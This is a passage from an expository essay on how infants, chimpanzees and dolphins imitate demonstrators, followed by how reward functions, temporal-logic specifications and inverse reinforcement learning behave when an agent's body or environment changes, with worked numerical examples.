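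They tested this with 69 infants. When the adult addressed the infants, 64.7 percent copied the head touch if the adult's hands had been free, and 23.5 percent if they had been occupied. When the infants merely saw the adult from a play area about two meters away, the two rates did not differ significantly. Infants looked at the demonstration for similar lengths of time in all conditions, which counts against a simple version of the distraction account, though they may have attended to different details.

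A second experiment found that copying also depended on the head touch having a purpose. When the adult stopped about two centimeters short of the lamp and it stayed dark, far fewer infants copied her, even though she had addressed them in the same way. Her presence when they got the lamp made no significant difference, so they were probably not copying just to please her.

The original two conditions have therefore produced a similar gap several times. Across the 2002 experiment, Beisert's repeat and Király's version in which the adult addressed the infant, 30 of 44 infants copied when the adult's hands were free and 11 of 45 when they were occupied. But Heimann and colleagues found no gap in two studies with 63 children, whose average ages were about 13 to 17 months. In those studies, 46.2 percent copied when the hands were visible and 45.9 percent when they were covered. A gap as large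 as the earlier ones would probably have shown up in a sample of that size.

One possible reason is that the adult in their study covered her hands without shivering or saying she was cold, so the children had less reason to see the blanket as a constraint. This can't be the whole explanation, because Paulus and colleagues also left out the pretense of being cold and still found a gap. The effect seems real in some setups but fragile, and nobody has settled what causes it.

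Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, argues more generally against the rational reading. To allow for a demonstrator's limits, an infant would have to know what the demonstrator's body can do, relate that body to its own and consider what the demonstrator could have done instead. Paulus doubts that one-year-olds can do any of these. In one study he cites, even two-and-a-half-year-olds had trouble choosing whether a tall or a short person should fetch something from a high cupboard.

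The first part of this argument is right about what the task requires, since no one can set aside a limit they haven't noticed. The cupboard evidence is less convincing, because choosing a helper involves comparing two people and predicting what each could do, whereas an infant at the lamp may only need to see that the adult's hands are full.

### Chimpanzees and useless steps

In *Enculturated chimpanzees imitate rationally* (2007), Buttelmann, Carpenter and colleagues gave a version of the lamp test to chimpanzees that had grown up in close contact with people. A person operated six devices with his forehead or foot, or by sitting on them, while his hands were either free or occupied. The chimpanzees used the same unusual body part more often when his hands had been free, as the infants had in the 2002 study.

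Paulus finds this puzzling because of five experiments by Jennifer Vonk and Francys Subiaul. In those experiments, chimpanzees could ask either of two people for food, but only one had the free arms or legs needed to pass it. The chimpanzees failed to pick that person. If they can't tell who is able to act, it is hard to see how they could allow for a demonstrator's inability to act. However, the tasks were different, and the two groups of chimpanzees may also have differed in their experience with people.

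Experience with people may matter a great deal here. Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012), in *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, removed physical information from their demonstrations, leaving only the actions to copy, and the chimpanzees didn't copy them. Similarly, *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005), which used a procedure like Meltzoff's, found that chimpanzees mainly reproduced results while children often reproduced actions. An animal that rarely copies movements will appear to have extracted the goal whether or not it has considered the demonstrator's limits. The hands-free condition matters because it shows whether the animal would otherwise have copied the movement.

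Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared young chimpanzees from an African sanctuary with children aged three to four. Both groups watched a person use a tool to get a reward out of a box. Some of the steps were useless, such as tapping on top of the box, but observers couldn't tell which ones when the box was opaque. When a transparent box let them see which steps mattered, the chimpanzees stopped performing the useless ones, while the children continued. Bownds (2006), in *What makes young kids different from young chimps?*, sums up this contrast by calling the children less critical imitators.

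If the goal is only to get the reward, the chimpanzees separated it from the movement better than the children did. But the children may have understood the task differently. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* describes an experiment in which an adult touched each bead to her forehead while making a necklace. Children copied this only when they heard that everyone there always did it that way. A child who takes the demonstration as a lesson in how people do things would see the extra steps as part of the task and leaving them out as a mistake.

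### Who decides what matches

The psychologist Louis Herman's dolphins had to copy movements across a much larger difference in bodies. When a person raised a leg, the dolphins, which have no legs, raised their tails. They could evidently relate a movement to a body part with a different anatomy. The tail is a sensible match because it is at the same end of the body, but a flipper would also make sense because it is a limb. Experimenters have to decide which counts as correct before scoring the response. Raising a leg also has no obvious result beyond the movement, so the dolphins' success is weak evidence about whether they could find a goal behind it.

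The infant experiments involve the same decision, although it is easier to miss there. Király and colleagues counted a head touch if any part of the infant's head came within ten centimeters of the lamp. Of the 28 infants who met this standard in their first experiment, only three began by touching the lamp with the forehead, as the adult had. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, and eight came close without touching. Under a stricter rule, hardly any of them would have counted as imitating her. The researchers chose the looser rule, which may well fit what the infants were trying to do.

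The experimenters also chose the goal. Meltzoff decided in advance that the goal was to pull the dumbbell apart, and the lamp had one obvious effect, so it was easy to guess why anyone would touch it. These experiments provide good evidence that young children can produce the result a demonstrator intended instead of copying the failed movements, and weaker evidence that they discount movements forced by a constraint such as a blanket. They don't show how an observer would choose among several plausible goals when no experimenter has picked one.

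The constraints were also unusually easy to discount. The adult at the lamp had the same kind of hands as the infant and was only holding something, so the infant could tell what she would normally have done. A two-fingered robot watching a human hand has no such normal case to compare against, because the difference between their bodies is permanent and affects almost every movement it sees.

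## Why one reward function can ask for different behavior in another environment

An infant watching an adult has to work out the goal, but nobody has to guess a goal that a designer has written down as a reward function. The same reward function can still require different behavior when only the environment or the body changes, even if the agent optimizes it perfectly.

In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) compare a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and produces a policy. A good program should work for every input, but they argue that designers often have to change the reward values when the environment changes.

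### A penalty that stops working

In their example, a robot has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table. It can start in two ways:

- Action $a_1$ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal.
- Action $a_2$ usually takes it through a harmless state to the goal. With *slip probability* $p$, it lands in another bad state instead and stays stuck there forever.

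The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state. That chance is zero for $a_1$ and $1-p$ for $a_2$, so $a_2$ is the right choice whenever $p$ is below 1.

Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and $-r$ for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. Since $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$, being stuck forever costs $5r$. The two actions are then worth

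$$V(a_1) = 0.8 - r, \qquad V(a_2) = 0.8(1-p) - 5pr.$$

The robot prefers $a_2$ if $r(1-5p) > 0.8p$. When $p$ is below 0.2, this means that $r$ has to be greater than $0.8p/(1-5p)$.

| Slip probability | Penalties that make the robot choose $a_2$ |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Above 0.053 |
| 0.10 | Above 0.16 |
| 0.15 | Above 0.48 |
| 0.19 | Above 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | None |

The penalty applies to each step in a bad state. Action $a_1$ always leads to one such step, while $a_2$ leads to $5p$ of them on average, after discounting. Once $5p$ reaches 1, raising the penalty lowers the value of $a_2$ at least as much as that of $a_1$. The designer could still get the robot to choose $a_2$ by making $r$ negative, but that would reward the robot for bumping into things.

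If the designer sets $r$ to 0.2 for a robot that slips 10 percent of the time, the robot correctly chooses $a_2$, which is worth 0.62 against 0.6 for $a_1$. A second robot with worn wheels slips 15 percent of the time, which lowers the value of $a_2$ to 0.53. It therefore chooses $a_1$ and bumps into the table every time, although it could have reached the goal cleanly in 85 percent of runs. The reward's meaning has changed without any obvious sign, because the reward function is the same and the second robot optimizes it perfectly.

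The range is even narrower for a robot that discounts future rewards less. For a discount factor $\gamma$, a workable penalty exists only if the slip probability $p$ is below $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a slip probability of 1 percent is too high.

Littman and colleagues' conclusion that no reward function gives the right incentives when $p$ is 0.3 is true only if all bad states carry the same penalty. A designer who knew the map could set a penalty of 1 for the bad state on the way to the goal and none for the trap, and the robot would then choose $a_2$ for every $p$ below 1. But a trap with no penalty could be a disaster in another environment, so the designer would have to set the penalties again there.

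### A rule about the whole run

Littman and colleagues propose describing the task in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a formal language for statements about how events unfold over time. Besides "and", "or" and "not", it has operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". The robot's task becomes

$$\neg b \;\mathcal{U}\; g,$$

which means "not bad until goal". A run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and the agent maximizes the probability of satisfying it. Action $a_1$ therefore scores 0 and $a_2$ scores $1-p$, so no one has to choose a penalty.

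The formula succeeds where the single penalty fails because it depends on what has already happened. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, so the robot gets the same reward at the goal whether or not it hit the table on the way. To turn the formula into a reward, we can give the robot a small memory that records whether it has entered a bad state. The robot earns 1 if it reaches the goal without having entered a bad state, and 0 otherwise.

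Littman and colleagues also tried a two-part task on a grid of 25 cells. The agent had to reach a red cell without touching a blue one and then go on to a green cell. It walked around a blue wall to reach red and then straight through the wall to reach green, because the ban on blue had ended. The memory needed for this task increased the number of states from 25 to 98.

The formula refers to "bad" and "goal", so it can apply to different bodies, but someone still has to say which states of each body count as bad. For example, a robot with a wide base may touch the table at a position where a narrow one would not. This is part of the correspondence problem, and temporal logic doesn't solve it.

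### The cost of ignoring time

A formula can also be too strict to learn from experience. Suppose the task is to stay in a good state forever, and an action keeps the agent there with some probability at each step. If that probability is exactly 1, the action satisfies the formula. If it is 0.999999, the agent will eventually leave, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0. No fixed number of trials is enough to reliably tell these two cases apart. Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because a sufficiently accurate model of the environment always leads to a nearly optimal policy.

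Littman and colleagues therefore give each operator a fixed chance of expiring at every step, in a version called *geometric linear temporal logic* (GLTL). If that chance is 10 percent, the rule "stay in the good state" applies for about ten steps on average, so a one-in-a-million chance of leaving that state hardly matters.

This makes the task learnable, but the time limit makes the specification depend on the environment again. Suppose a robot can take a safe route of four steps or a short one of two steps with a 30 percent chance of hitting something. With a 10 percent chance of expiry at each step, it satisfies the formula with probability $0.9^4 = 0.66$ on the safe route and $0.7 \times 0.9^2 = 0.57$ on the short one, so it takes the safe route. A slower robot that needs three times as many steps gets 0.28 and 0.37, so it takes the short route. Plain LTL would favor the safe route for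 both robots. In the original example, GLTL still favors $a_2$ for every $p$ below 1, because $a_1$ always breaks the rule and scores 0, while $a_2$ has some chance of satisfying it.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that even for a task as simple as "eventually reach the goal", no discounted reward is right for all transition probabilities, however much memory the reward uses.

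Their proof compares a quick action that may fail with a slow one that always succeeds eventually. Suppose the quick action reaches the goal at once with probability 0.9, while the slow one takes about 1,000 steps on average. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the quick action is worth 0.9 and the slow one about 0.09. The agent therefore chooses the quick action, even though the slow one is more likely to reach the goal. Changing the reward may help in this environment, but there will be another where the slow action takes even longer and the agent again chooses the quick one.

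One alternative is to use the average reward per step over an endless run. Alur and colleagues give the agent a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal. Its long-run average is then 1 if it ever reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of success, whatever the transition probabilities are.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) extends this approach to every task that LTL can express. For example, a car might have to visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, an average reward can't capture this task, because a single visit doesn't change an average over an infinite run. With a finite memory, a suitable reward exists for every LTL task. This reward depends on the states and actions but not on the transition probabilities, so a body with different actions may need a new one.

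Average rewards bring back the learning problem, however. An algorithm can approach the best policy in the limit, but no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a bounded number of steps. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) restores such a guarantee by discounting the operators, much as GLTL does. Designers therefore must choose between a specification that ignores time but is hard to learn reliably and one that is easier to learn but may favor different behavior when the robot is slower.

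### Hints that cancel out on only one body

Designers also use rewards to help agents learn. If the only reward comes at the goal, an agent may wander for a long time before finding it, so a designer may add smaller rewards along the way. These can accidentally create a new task. For instance, an agent that earns a point for each step toward the goal may walk back and forth to collect points.

*Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

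$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The final term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, shrinks to zero over a long run if there is discounting, and is zero without discounting if the run ends in a state with zero potential. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and it is the same for every policy from that starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

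The derivation doesn't depend on the transition dynamics, so shaping in this form is harmless in any body. Problems arise when the reward ties the added terms to actions instead of to the states those actions lead to.

In a small example without discounting, action $a$ leads to state X and action $b$ leads to state Y. The true reward is 0 for leaving X and 1 for leaving Y, and the run then ends. The designer adds a potential of −10 at X and 0 everywhere else, which adds −10 to the reward for entering X and 10 to the reward for leaving it. Only $a$ leads to X in this body, so the designer can attach the −10 to choosing $a$ instead of entering X without changing any rewards the body receives. The designer then uses the same reward function in a body where $a$ leads to Y and $b$ leads to X.

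| Body and action | Leads to | Reward for the action | Reward for leaving | Shaped total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First body, $a$ | X | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First body, $b$ | Y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swapped body, $a$ | Y | −10 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Swapped body, $b$ | X | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

On the first body, the shaped and true totals agree, and the agent correctly chooses $b$. On the swapped body, it still chooses $b$, because the shaped total is 10 for $b$ and −9 for $a$, but it gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1. The penalty of 10 is still attached to action $a$ and the bonus of 10 to state X, but $a$ no longer leads to X, so the two no longer cancel. If the penalty had been attached to entering X, the totals on the swapped body would have been 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and the agent would have chosen correctly.

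Even the harmless form of shaping can fail if the discount factor changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, imagine an agent that can go to its destination directly or through a middle state. We can add $\gamma x$ to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract $x$ from the reward for leaving it. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $x = 100$, the agent gains 90 now and loses 100 one step later. That loss is discounted to 90, so the two changes cancel. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 uses the same reward, the loss is discounted only to 95, so the shaping lowers the detour's value by 5.

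### One task in several environments

A designer who knows that a reward will be used in several bodies might look for a reward that works in all of them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied when this is possible. In the simplest version, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if all of those policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower value.

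Even in one environment, some tasks can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step. An example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's location. The agent may go north everywhere or east everywhere, but it may not mix the two. No such reward can make all the consistent policies better than all the mixed ones.

Their Theorem 4.7 states that even when a task has a reward in each environment, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. The proof uses two environments in which the agent starts with equal probability in one of two places, called left and right here.

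In the first environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is, on the left or the right, and action 2 moves it to the other side. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right.

In the first environment, this policy brings the agent to the left and keeps it there, so a reward of 1 for being on the left and −1 for being on the right expresses the task. In the second, the same policy keeps the agent on the right, so expressing the task requires swapping the two rewards. A single reward function that depends only on the state can't favor the left in one environment and the right in the other.

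This example defines the task by the agent's actions, so "the same task" means taking the same actions, whatever their effects. A designer who wanted the agent on the left would say that the first reward was still correct and that the acceptable policies had changed. The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If the reward could depend on actions, a reward of 1 for each prescribed action would work in both environments. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, but they don't prove this.

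Alur and colleagues partly fill this gap. They define the task as reaching the goal and let the reward depend on actions and even on the whole history. In any one environment they consider, a designer could reward the agent for choosing the better action, but no single discounted reward works for all the possible transition probabilities. Their result covers infinitely many environments, so a designer with only a few robots may still find one reward that works for all of them.

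Proposition 4.6 of Abel and colleagues applies to that situation. Given a finite list of environments with the same states and actions, an efficient algorithm finds one reward that expresses the task in all of them, or reports that none exists. It works in three steps:

1. For each environment, it calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less. It does the same for the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single choice.
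2. A policy's value is the sum of these visit counts multiplied by the unknown rewards. The algorithm can therefore write "this policy must be better than that one" as a linear inequality.
3. It puts the inequalities from all the environments together and looks for rewards that satisfy every one of them, using a standard method called linear programming.

In the left-and-right example, the first environment requires a higher reward on the left and the second requires a higher reward on the right, so the algorithm reports that no state-only reward satisfies both.

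The slipping robot shows the same idea with one unknown, the penalty for bad states. For slip probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the penalty must be above 0.053, 0.16 and 0.48 respectively, so any value above 0.48 works for all three. If the designer adds a robot with a slip probability of 0.30, no penalty works for all four as long as every bad state has the same penalty.

Abel and colleagues take Theorem 4.7 to mean that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will be in, but their own algorithm shows that a complete list of possible environments can be enough. The designer still has to know the dynamics of every environment on the list, and the bodies must share the same actions. A hand and a gripper generally don't share actions, so someone would first have to decide which of their actions correspond.

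### Rewards that training can't tell apart

The shaped reward in the earlier example led to the right choice on the first body, so nobody watching that body could have discovered the problem. This matters for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behavior alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how severe the problem can be.

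Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One reward function gives 0 in both states, and another gives 100 in the first and −100 in the second. Both average zero, so an agent that maximizes expected reward behaves the same way under both. If the action later leads to the first state 90 percent of the time, the second function's average becomes 80, and if it does so only 10 percent of the time, the average becomes −80. We can choose the two values to keep the original average at zero and produce any average we like under the new probabilities.

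Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid that wraps around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The floor is slippery during training, so an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right, or diagonally down-right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way.

| Actual movement | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
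| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since $(1+1+1)/3$ and $(-1+2+2)/3$ are both 1. Trying to go left earns an average of −1, and trying to go up or down earns an average of 0. The best policy under either reward is always to try to go right, so watching the agent on this floor, however long, cannot show which reward it has.

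On a floor with good grip, the agent always moves straight. Reward 1 still favors going right, but Reward 2 now favors going left. If Reward 1 is the true goal but the learner inferred Reward 2, its agent will do as badly as possible, earning −1 at every step instead of 1.

The general theorem covers the three most common models of behavior in inverse reinforcement learning, including perfectly optimal behavior. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in exactly the opposite order. If the new dynamics differ from the old, two rewards that both fit the observed behavior can be a distance of 1 apart. This can happen even if the dynamics differ in only one state, because one reward function can heavily reward visits to that state while another heavily penalizes them.

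### How much this matters for ordinary tasks

These theorems establish that a bad alternative exists, but a learner may not choose it. Reward 2 penalizes the agent for going straight right and rewards it for skidding in the same general direction. Few people would have such a goal, and a learner that preferred simple rewards would probably choose Reward 1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that one contrived counterexample can invalidate a guarantee even if most rewards cause no problems. They suggest restricting the rewards a learner may consider, but warn that the true reward has to remain among them.

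The size of the rewards matters too. Suppose the probability of reaching the first state in the earlier example changes only from 50 to 51 percent. Rewards of 100 and −100 then average 2, and an average of 100 would require rewards of 5,000 and −5,000. If every reward had to lie between −1 and 1, the average could change by at most 0.02 per step. That change could still add up over a long run or decide a close choice, but the limit on rewards makes a complete reversal much less likely after a small change.

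A learned reward may contain terms that no person would write. If shaping terms, or rewards and penalties that cancel out, don't affect behavior in training, the demonstrations can't rule them out. Whether such terms appear in practice depends on the learning method, so theorems alone can't show how common the problem is. Demonstrations from several environments can rule out some of the false rewards.

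The slipping robot is a more ordinary case because its reward has no hidden terms. The effect requires only a penalty and a change in how often something goes wrong, and both are common in robotics. Littman and colleagues report the same effect in large and natural problems, although they give no figures.

Whether a change in behavior is a mistake depends on why the designer chose the penalty. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each pen it puts in a cup and loses 3 for each pen it drops. It will try to move a pen only if the chance of dropping it is below 25 percent, so a robot whose gripper drops 30 percent of pens will leave them all on the table. If a dropped pen is three times as bad as a delivered pen is good, the robot is right to leave them. If the designer chose 3 only to make an earlier robot careful, the new robot has failed at the task the designer intended. Littman and colleagues therefore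 think that rewards work best when all the outcomes have a common unit, such as money, time or energy. Scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork is much harder to measure in such a unit.

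## What evidence from several environments reveals about the goal

A false reward that fits an expert's behavior in one environment may not fit it in another. In the previous section, the shaped reward led an agent with the swapped body to choose action $b$, where an expert with the true goal would choose $a$. One expert demonstration with that body would have exposed the error. Whether a few more environments are enough to identify the goal depends on what they have in common.

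### What one environment leaves open

Most of the theory assumes an expert that is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, where $Q$ is the action's total value and $\lambda$ (the *temperature*) sets how random the expert is. This randomness helps the observer, who can use how often the expert chooses each action to infer how much better one action is than another.

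Suppose the expert chooses $a$ 73 percent of the time and $b$ 27 percent. With $\lambda = 1$, this means $a$ is worth one point more than $b$ in total. Action $a$ leads to state X and $b$ leads to state Y, so the extra point might come from $a$ itself or from X being worth more than Y. To find out which, we can watch the same expert in an environment where both actions lead to Y. If it still chooses $a$ 73 percent of the time, the extra point comes from the action. If it chooses each action half the time, the extra point comes from X being worth more than Y.

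Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from an earlier theorem that describes this ambiguity exactly. Given the expert's policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward fits:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

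The expert's behavior doesn't determine $v$, so one number per state remains free. On a grid with 100 cells and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers, one for each action in each cell. Knowing the policy exactly fixes 300 of them and leaves 100 free.

We can picture a reward as a point in a space with one dimension for each pair of state and action. Moving the point in some directions changes the expert's behavior, while moving it in others doesn't. The directions that change nothing are the shaping terms from the previous section, averaged over the next state:

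$$N_P = \Big\{\, v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') \;:\; v \text{ any function of the state} \Big\}.$$

The *identifiable subspace* $U_P$ contains all directions at right angles to $N_P$. Demonstrations under dynamics $P$ reveal only the part of the reward that lies in $U_P$.

### The rank condition for two experts

If two experts share a reward but act under different dynamics, a false reward can survive only if its difference from the true one lies in both $N_1$ and $N_2$. One such difference always exists, since adding the same constant to every reward never changes behavior. Rolland and colleagues give a test for whether there are any others:

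$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma_1 P_1,\;\; E-\gamma_2 P_2\,\big] = 2|S| - 1.$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, and $E$ is a matrix that copies each state's number to all of its actions. Each half of the large matrix has $|S|$ columns, which span the ambiguous directions of one environment. The rank counts how many of the $2|S|$ columns are independent. The two policies together determine the reward up to a constant exactly when only one column is redundant, because that constant is then the only ambiguity the two environments share.

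Ordinary differences between environments can satisfy the condition. In 100 randomly generated trials with 18 states, the rank was always 35, the highest possible value. On a grid of 100 cells, it was enough for the agent's moves to be random 20 percent of the time in one environment and 40 percent in the other.

The condition always fails if the state includes something that no action can affect, such as the wind. Watching more experts can't show whether the reward is higher in a north wind, because no expert can change the wind. This doesn't matter as long as the new agent can't change it either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition for using the learned reward in a particular new environment, which is that watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. On a windy grid with 400 states, four experts in different winds were enough to find the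 best policy for any other wind. A new body that could shut the wind out would break the assumption behind this result.

### Why two different environments may not be enough

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. Real observers see only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition can then be nearly useless. Their example has a good state worth 1 per step, a bad state worth 0, and two actions.

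- In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75 percent of the time, whatever it does.
- In the second, it lands there 25 percent of the time, except that action 0 in the bad state raises this chance by a small amount $\beta$.

The first expert has no reason to prefer either action, so its behavior fits the opposite reward perfectly. The second expert has a slight reason to avoid action 0 in the bad state. With $\beta = 0.01$, a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, it chooses that action 49.8 percent of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2 percent of the time. An observer would need to see the expert choose in that state roughly 200,000 times to tell the two rewards apart reliably. The rank condition still holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

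The error causes a large loss of reward in a third environment, where the agent can stay in the good state or leave it. Without the bonus for randomness, an agent with the true reward stays and earns 9.5 on average, while an agent with the opposite reward leaves at every opportunity and earns 5.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with the *principal angles* between the two ambiguous subspaces, which measure how much the subspaces differ in direction. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant, so the useful measure is the second smallest, $\theta_2$.

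To see why, we can picture each expert's demonstrations as limiting the reward to a strip, whose width reflects the uncertainty from limited data. The true reward lies where the two strips cross. If they cross at 90 degrees, the farthest corner of the overlap is 1.4 times half a strip's width from the center. At 10 degrees it is about 11 times as far as half the width, and at 1 degree about 115 times. In the theorem, if both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the transfer loss under *any* new dynamics is at most

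$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem and the expert's randomness.

With only one expert, a similar guarantee holds only if the dynamics change little, meaning that the *largest* angle between the old and new subspaces is small. An observer therefore needs either demonstrations from environments that differ a lot from each other or a new environment that is similar to the old one.

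These guarantees are very loose. For the usual kind of randomness, the bound includes the number of actions raised to the power $2 + 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is about 17 million for four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. But the angles predicted the direction of the results in a small experiment. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged actions.

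Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study transfer from one environment to a single known destination. They estimate the reward and the values in the new environment together, which cancels the main effect of errors in the first estimate. However, they must first choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, for example by fixing the average reward in each state. Their error bounds apply to the reward they choose, and the demonstrations can't show whether it is the intended one.

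### Choosing where to watch the expert

Changing an environment is often easier than collecting a demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can change an object's weight or friction without much trouble, but it needs a skilled operator to record each demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the conditions in which the expert demonstrates.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$, the learner only has to find the weights $\theta$. The curvature of the best achievable value, $H_P = \nabla^2_\theta V_P^*(\theta)$, measures the information available under dynamics $P$. When curvature is high in some direction, a small change in the weights along that direction noticeably changes the expert's behavior, whereas demonstrations under $P$ reveal nothing about a direction with zero curvature.

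The method has four steps:

1. In a *warm-up*, the learner cycles through all the available dynamics and collects demonstrations under each. It needs a rough estimate of the reward first, because the information that an environment provides depends on the reward.
2. It fits the weights to all the demonstrations so far.
3. For each available $P$, it estimates how much new information a demonstration would add relative to the total already collected, $H_k$. It looks for the direction $u$ where this ratio is highest:

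$$g_k(P) = \max_{u}\; \frac{u^\top H_P\, u}{u^\top H_k\, u}.$$

4. It asks for demonstrations under the dynamics with the highest $g_k$ and returns to step 2.

For example, suppose the learner has collected 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. An environment that offers 10 more units about the first weight has a gain of 0.1, while one that offers 2 units about the second has a gain of 2. The learner chooses the second environment, although it offers less information in total.

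After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the largest transfer loss over the available dynamics is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

ignoring logarithms. Here $d_U$ is the number of identifiable directions and $d_\star$ measures how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The number of available dynamics affects only the length of the warm-up. For a learner that always takes the environments in turn, the proven bound grows with that number, because such a learner keeps returning to environments that have little left to reveal.

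Dynamics outside the available set add a second term, of order $g_\perp(P)\,B^2$. The factor $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best behavior under $P$ depends on directions that none of the available dynamics could identify, and $B$ limits the size of the weights. This term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. On the slippery floor from the previous section, for instance, even a million demonstrations would not show whether the agent wanted to go right or left on a floor with good grip.

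### Variety and number

Villin and colleagues first tested the method in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations, either from a single environment or from a set of ten. One kind of set contained environments that differed from each other by similar amounts, and the other mixed environments that were close to each other with some that stood apart. The researchers then measured the largest transfer loss over 1,000 new environments.

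| How the learner used 100 demonstrations | Loss × 100, evenly varied set | Loss × 100, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Learned a reward from ten, taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned a reward from ten, chosen after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Learned a reward from ten, chosen from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

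In the evenly varied set, spreading the same 100 demonstrations over ten environments cut the loss by more than 80 percent, and choosing the environments carefully added little. In the unevenly varied set, using the environments in turn cut the loss by only a fifth, while choosing them carefully cut it by about half. Variety in the conditions can therefore matter more than the number of demonstrations, if the conditions reveal different things about the reward. When Villin and colleagues built sets of environments that all revealed the same things, choosing among them gave no advantage.

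In the first two rows, a reward learned in a single environment did worse in new environments than a copied policy, which also limits the usual argument for learning rewards.

The number of demonstrations needed fell most in mazes with 49 cells and three possible goals. With 100 mazes available, a learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner that chose often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally valuable. A demonstration of a task that the expert can't complete may therefore reveal something that a successful demonstration doesn't.

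*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier method that also selects mazes as it learns. Using those mazes, it recovered all the goal squares and most of the lava squares. The newer method did better in the same kind of task and has a proven error rate, but the proof requires the warm-up, which made the results worse in practice. In the unevenly varied worlds, using a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up raised the loss over the ten training environments by about 15 percent. Choosing all the mazes before seeing any demonstrations did worse than taking them in turn.

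### When the assumptions fail

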